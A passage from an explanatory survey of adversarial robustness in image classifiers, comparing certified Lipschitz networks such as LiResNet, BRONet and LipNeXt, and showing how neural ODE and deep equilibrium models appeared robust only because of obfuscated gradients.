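Starting from 32 blocks of width 2,048, quadrupling the depth added 0.6 points. Doubling the width, which also quadruples the number of weights, added 3.8. The best depth at a fixed number of weights was 32 blocks, but the evidence for this is weak. The two results for 128 blocks appear to come from the same configuration, yet they differ by 2.1 points, more than the entire spread in the last column. Even with the higher figure, widening the network helped more than deepening it.

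### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The table compares LiResNet with BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) and LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255. The CIFAR-10 networks also trained on artificial images. The last column gives the time for one pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | Minutes per pass |
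|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | 82.1% | 70.1% | 45.6% | 35.0% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt, 32 blocks | 92.7% | 81.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 |

LipNeXt is deeper than LiResNet, but it is also far larger, with 512 million weights on CIFAR-10 and 2 billion on ImageNet. A version with 1 billion weights reached 40.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet and took 8.9 minutes per pass, less time than BRONet took with 86 million weights. LipNeXt is fast partly because it avoids Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers and make poor use of hardware designed for low-precision arithmetic.

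The total training time also depends on the number of passes over the data. LiResNet's original ImageNet training used 400 passes, which would take about 35 hours at 5.3 minutes each.

Data and network size seem to matter more than the method used to limit the layers' sensitivity. In one comparison using the same artificial CIFAR-10 images, networks built with seven different methods, each with 59 to 83 million weights, reached 76.4% to 78.3% certified accuracy. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt without adding images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, as happens in robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

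### The price of the guarantee

The most visible drawback is lower clean accuracy. LipNeXt, with 2 billion weights, classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 26 million weights. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's clean accuracy falls to 41.0% and its certified accuracy to 22.4%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to the tightly controlled constant, which limits what the added layers can express.

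Lipschitz networks lose more accuracy than standard networks as the number of classes grows. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. Over that range, the accuracy of a standard network fell by about 10%, while the clean and certified accuracy of the Lipschitz network both fell by about 30%.

Training also tends to take longer. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these constraints to a network that locates objects in images, reports about twice the training time of the standard version. Once trained, the constrained network runs just as fast, because its final weights fit into ordinary convolutions. Its accuracy was competitive on two datasets but lower than the standard version's on a third, Pascal VOC.

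The guarantee also covers only perturbations of limited Euclidean length, while most attacks discussed so far limit the largest change to any pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, about 12 times the usual certified test radius of 36/255. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the same image changes each value by about 0.65/255. Certified accuracy at that radius is therefore not comparable with accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

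*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the radius theorem for other measures of distance, but orthogonal layers don't control those distances well. Rotating (1, 1) by 45° can give (1.41, 0), which has the same Euclidean length but a larger maximum entry. In a layer with $m$ inputs, the maximum can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{m}$. Rotating or shifting an image can look like a small change to a person but be a very large one in Euclidean distance.

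Software errors can also invalidate the guarantee. The usual method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. This error multiplies across layers, so if the true constant of each layer in a 32-layer network is 1% above its estimate, the claimed radius can be about 37% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one published certifier. It declared 98.42% of MNIST images robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than its certificates allowed.

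### Networks defined by differential equations

Other researchers tried to obtain robustness from the stability of a physical or mathematical process. A residual block, $h + F(h)$, resembles one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(h)$$

A neural differential equation learns $F$, and a solver follows the equation from the input to a fixed end time. The solver's steps replace the layers. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) reported that these networks were more robust than ordinary convolutional networks to both random noise and attacks.

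Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, went further and built stability into the equation. In its simplest linear form, two variables follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -wz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = wx$$

The point $(x, z)$ moves in a circle, so any two points stay the same distance apart. For the nonlinear version, a theorem shows that sufficiently small input changes stay small at all later times. Unlike a certified radius, the theorem doesn't specify how small the input change has to be.

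The first results looked excellent. With such a block in place of its first layer and only standard training, a small ResNet reached 91.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same ResNet trained with TRADES reached 76.3% and 45.2%.

This robustness did not extend to other attacks. Accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that uses a different loss, and to 11.7% under one that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The TRADES network's accuracy under the same two attacks was 39.8% and 66.0%.

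Huang, Yu and colleagues traced the false result to the solver, which chose its step sizes according to the input and so disturbed the gradients that PGD relies on. In a larger network, a solver with adaptive steps gave 71.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while two solvers with fixed steps gave 0%. A neural differential equation without the stabilising design also dropped from 42.7% to 0%. These results cast doubt on the claim that these networks are inherently robust.

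### Networks defined by fixed points

A deep equilibrium model applies the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. It computes a state $z^*$ that satisfies

$$z^* = f(z^*, x)$$

where $x$ is the input. This resembles a network with infinitely many identical layers. Researchers expected such models to be robust because nearby states are drawn back to the fixed point.

This reasoning is flawed because a strongly attracting fixed point can still be very sensitive to the input. For a one-number example, let $f(z, x) = 0.9z + x$, so that $z^* = 10x$. If something disturbs $z$, each repetition removes a tenth of the remaining error. But an attacker changes $x$, which moves the fixed point itself, and a change of 0.1 in $x$ moves it by 1.

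Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that a model with standard training had 92.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under 10-step PGD. One adversarially trained model had 78.2% clean accuracy and 80.0% under PGD, which misleadingly suggested that the attack improved it. Its solver had not reached a fixed point, so the gradient formula was wrong. Its accuracy fell to 37.1% when the attack used a better gradient and to 6.0% under an attack without gradients.

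Adversarially trained equilibrium models were about as robust as ordinary networks when the solver converged and the attacks were adapted to the model. Under the stronger of PGD and AutoAttack for each network, the smaller equilibrium model reached 47.1% accuracy and a ResNet-18 of the same size reached 48.5%. The larger equilibrium model reached 51.7% and its ordinary counterpart 52.2%. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) describes equilibrium models as vulnerable unless researchers add adversarial training or another defence. Some restricted versions have robustness certificates, but Yang and colleagues note that the certification methods scale poorly.

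### Shaping distances layer by layer

A method first published in 2025 controls the distances between examples instead of the layer's Lipschitz constant. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train one layer at a time and freeze it before moving on to the next. Each layer minimises

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta L_{\text{class}}$$

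Here $d_F$ is the total squared distance between examples of different classes, $d_B$ is the same total for examples of the same class, and $L_{\text{class}}$ is an ordinary classification loss. The target ratio $\alpha$ and the weight $\beta$ are hyperparameters. The aim is to keep each class compact and separate from the others.

The experiments used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers that read the later layers lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than those that read the first. Ordinary training gave a less robust network. This suggests that depth can help when training controls each layer's geometry, but the evidence is weak. FGSM may miss adversarial perturbations because the networks' tanh units can have very small gradients. Also, the distance ratio describes only the training examples, so it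 doesn't limit how far a perturbation can move a new image.
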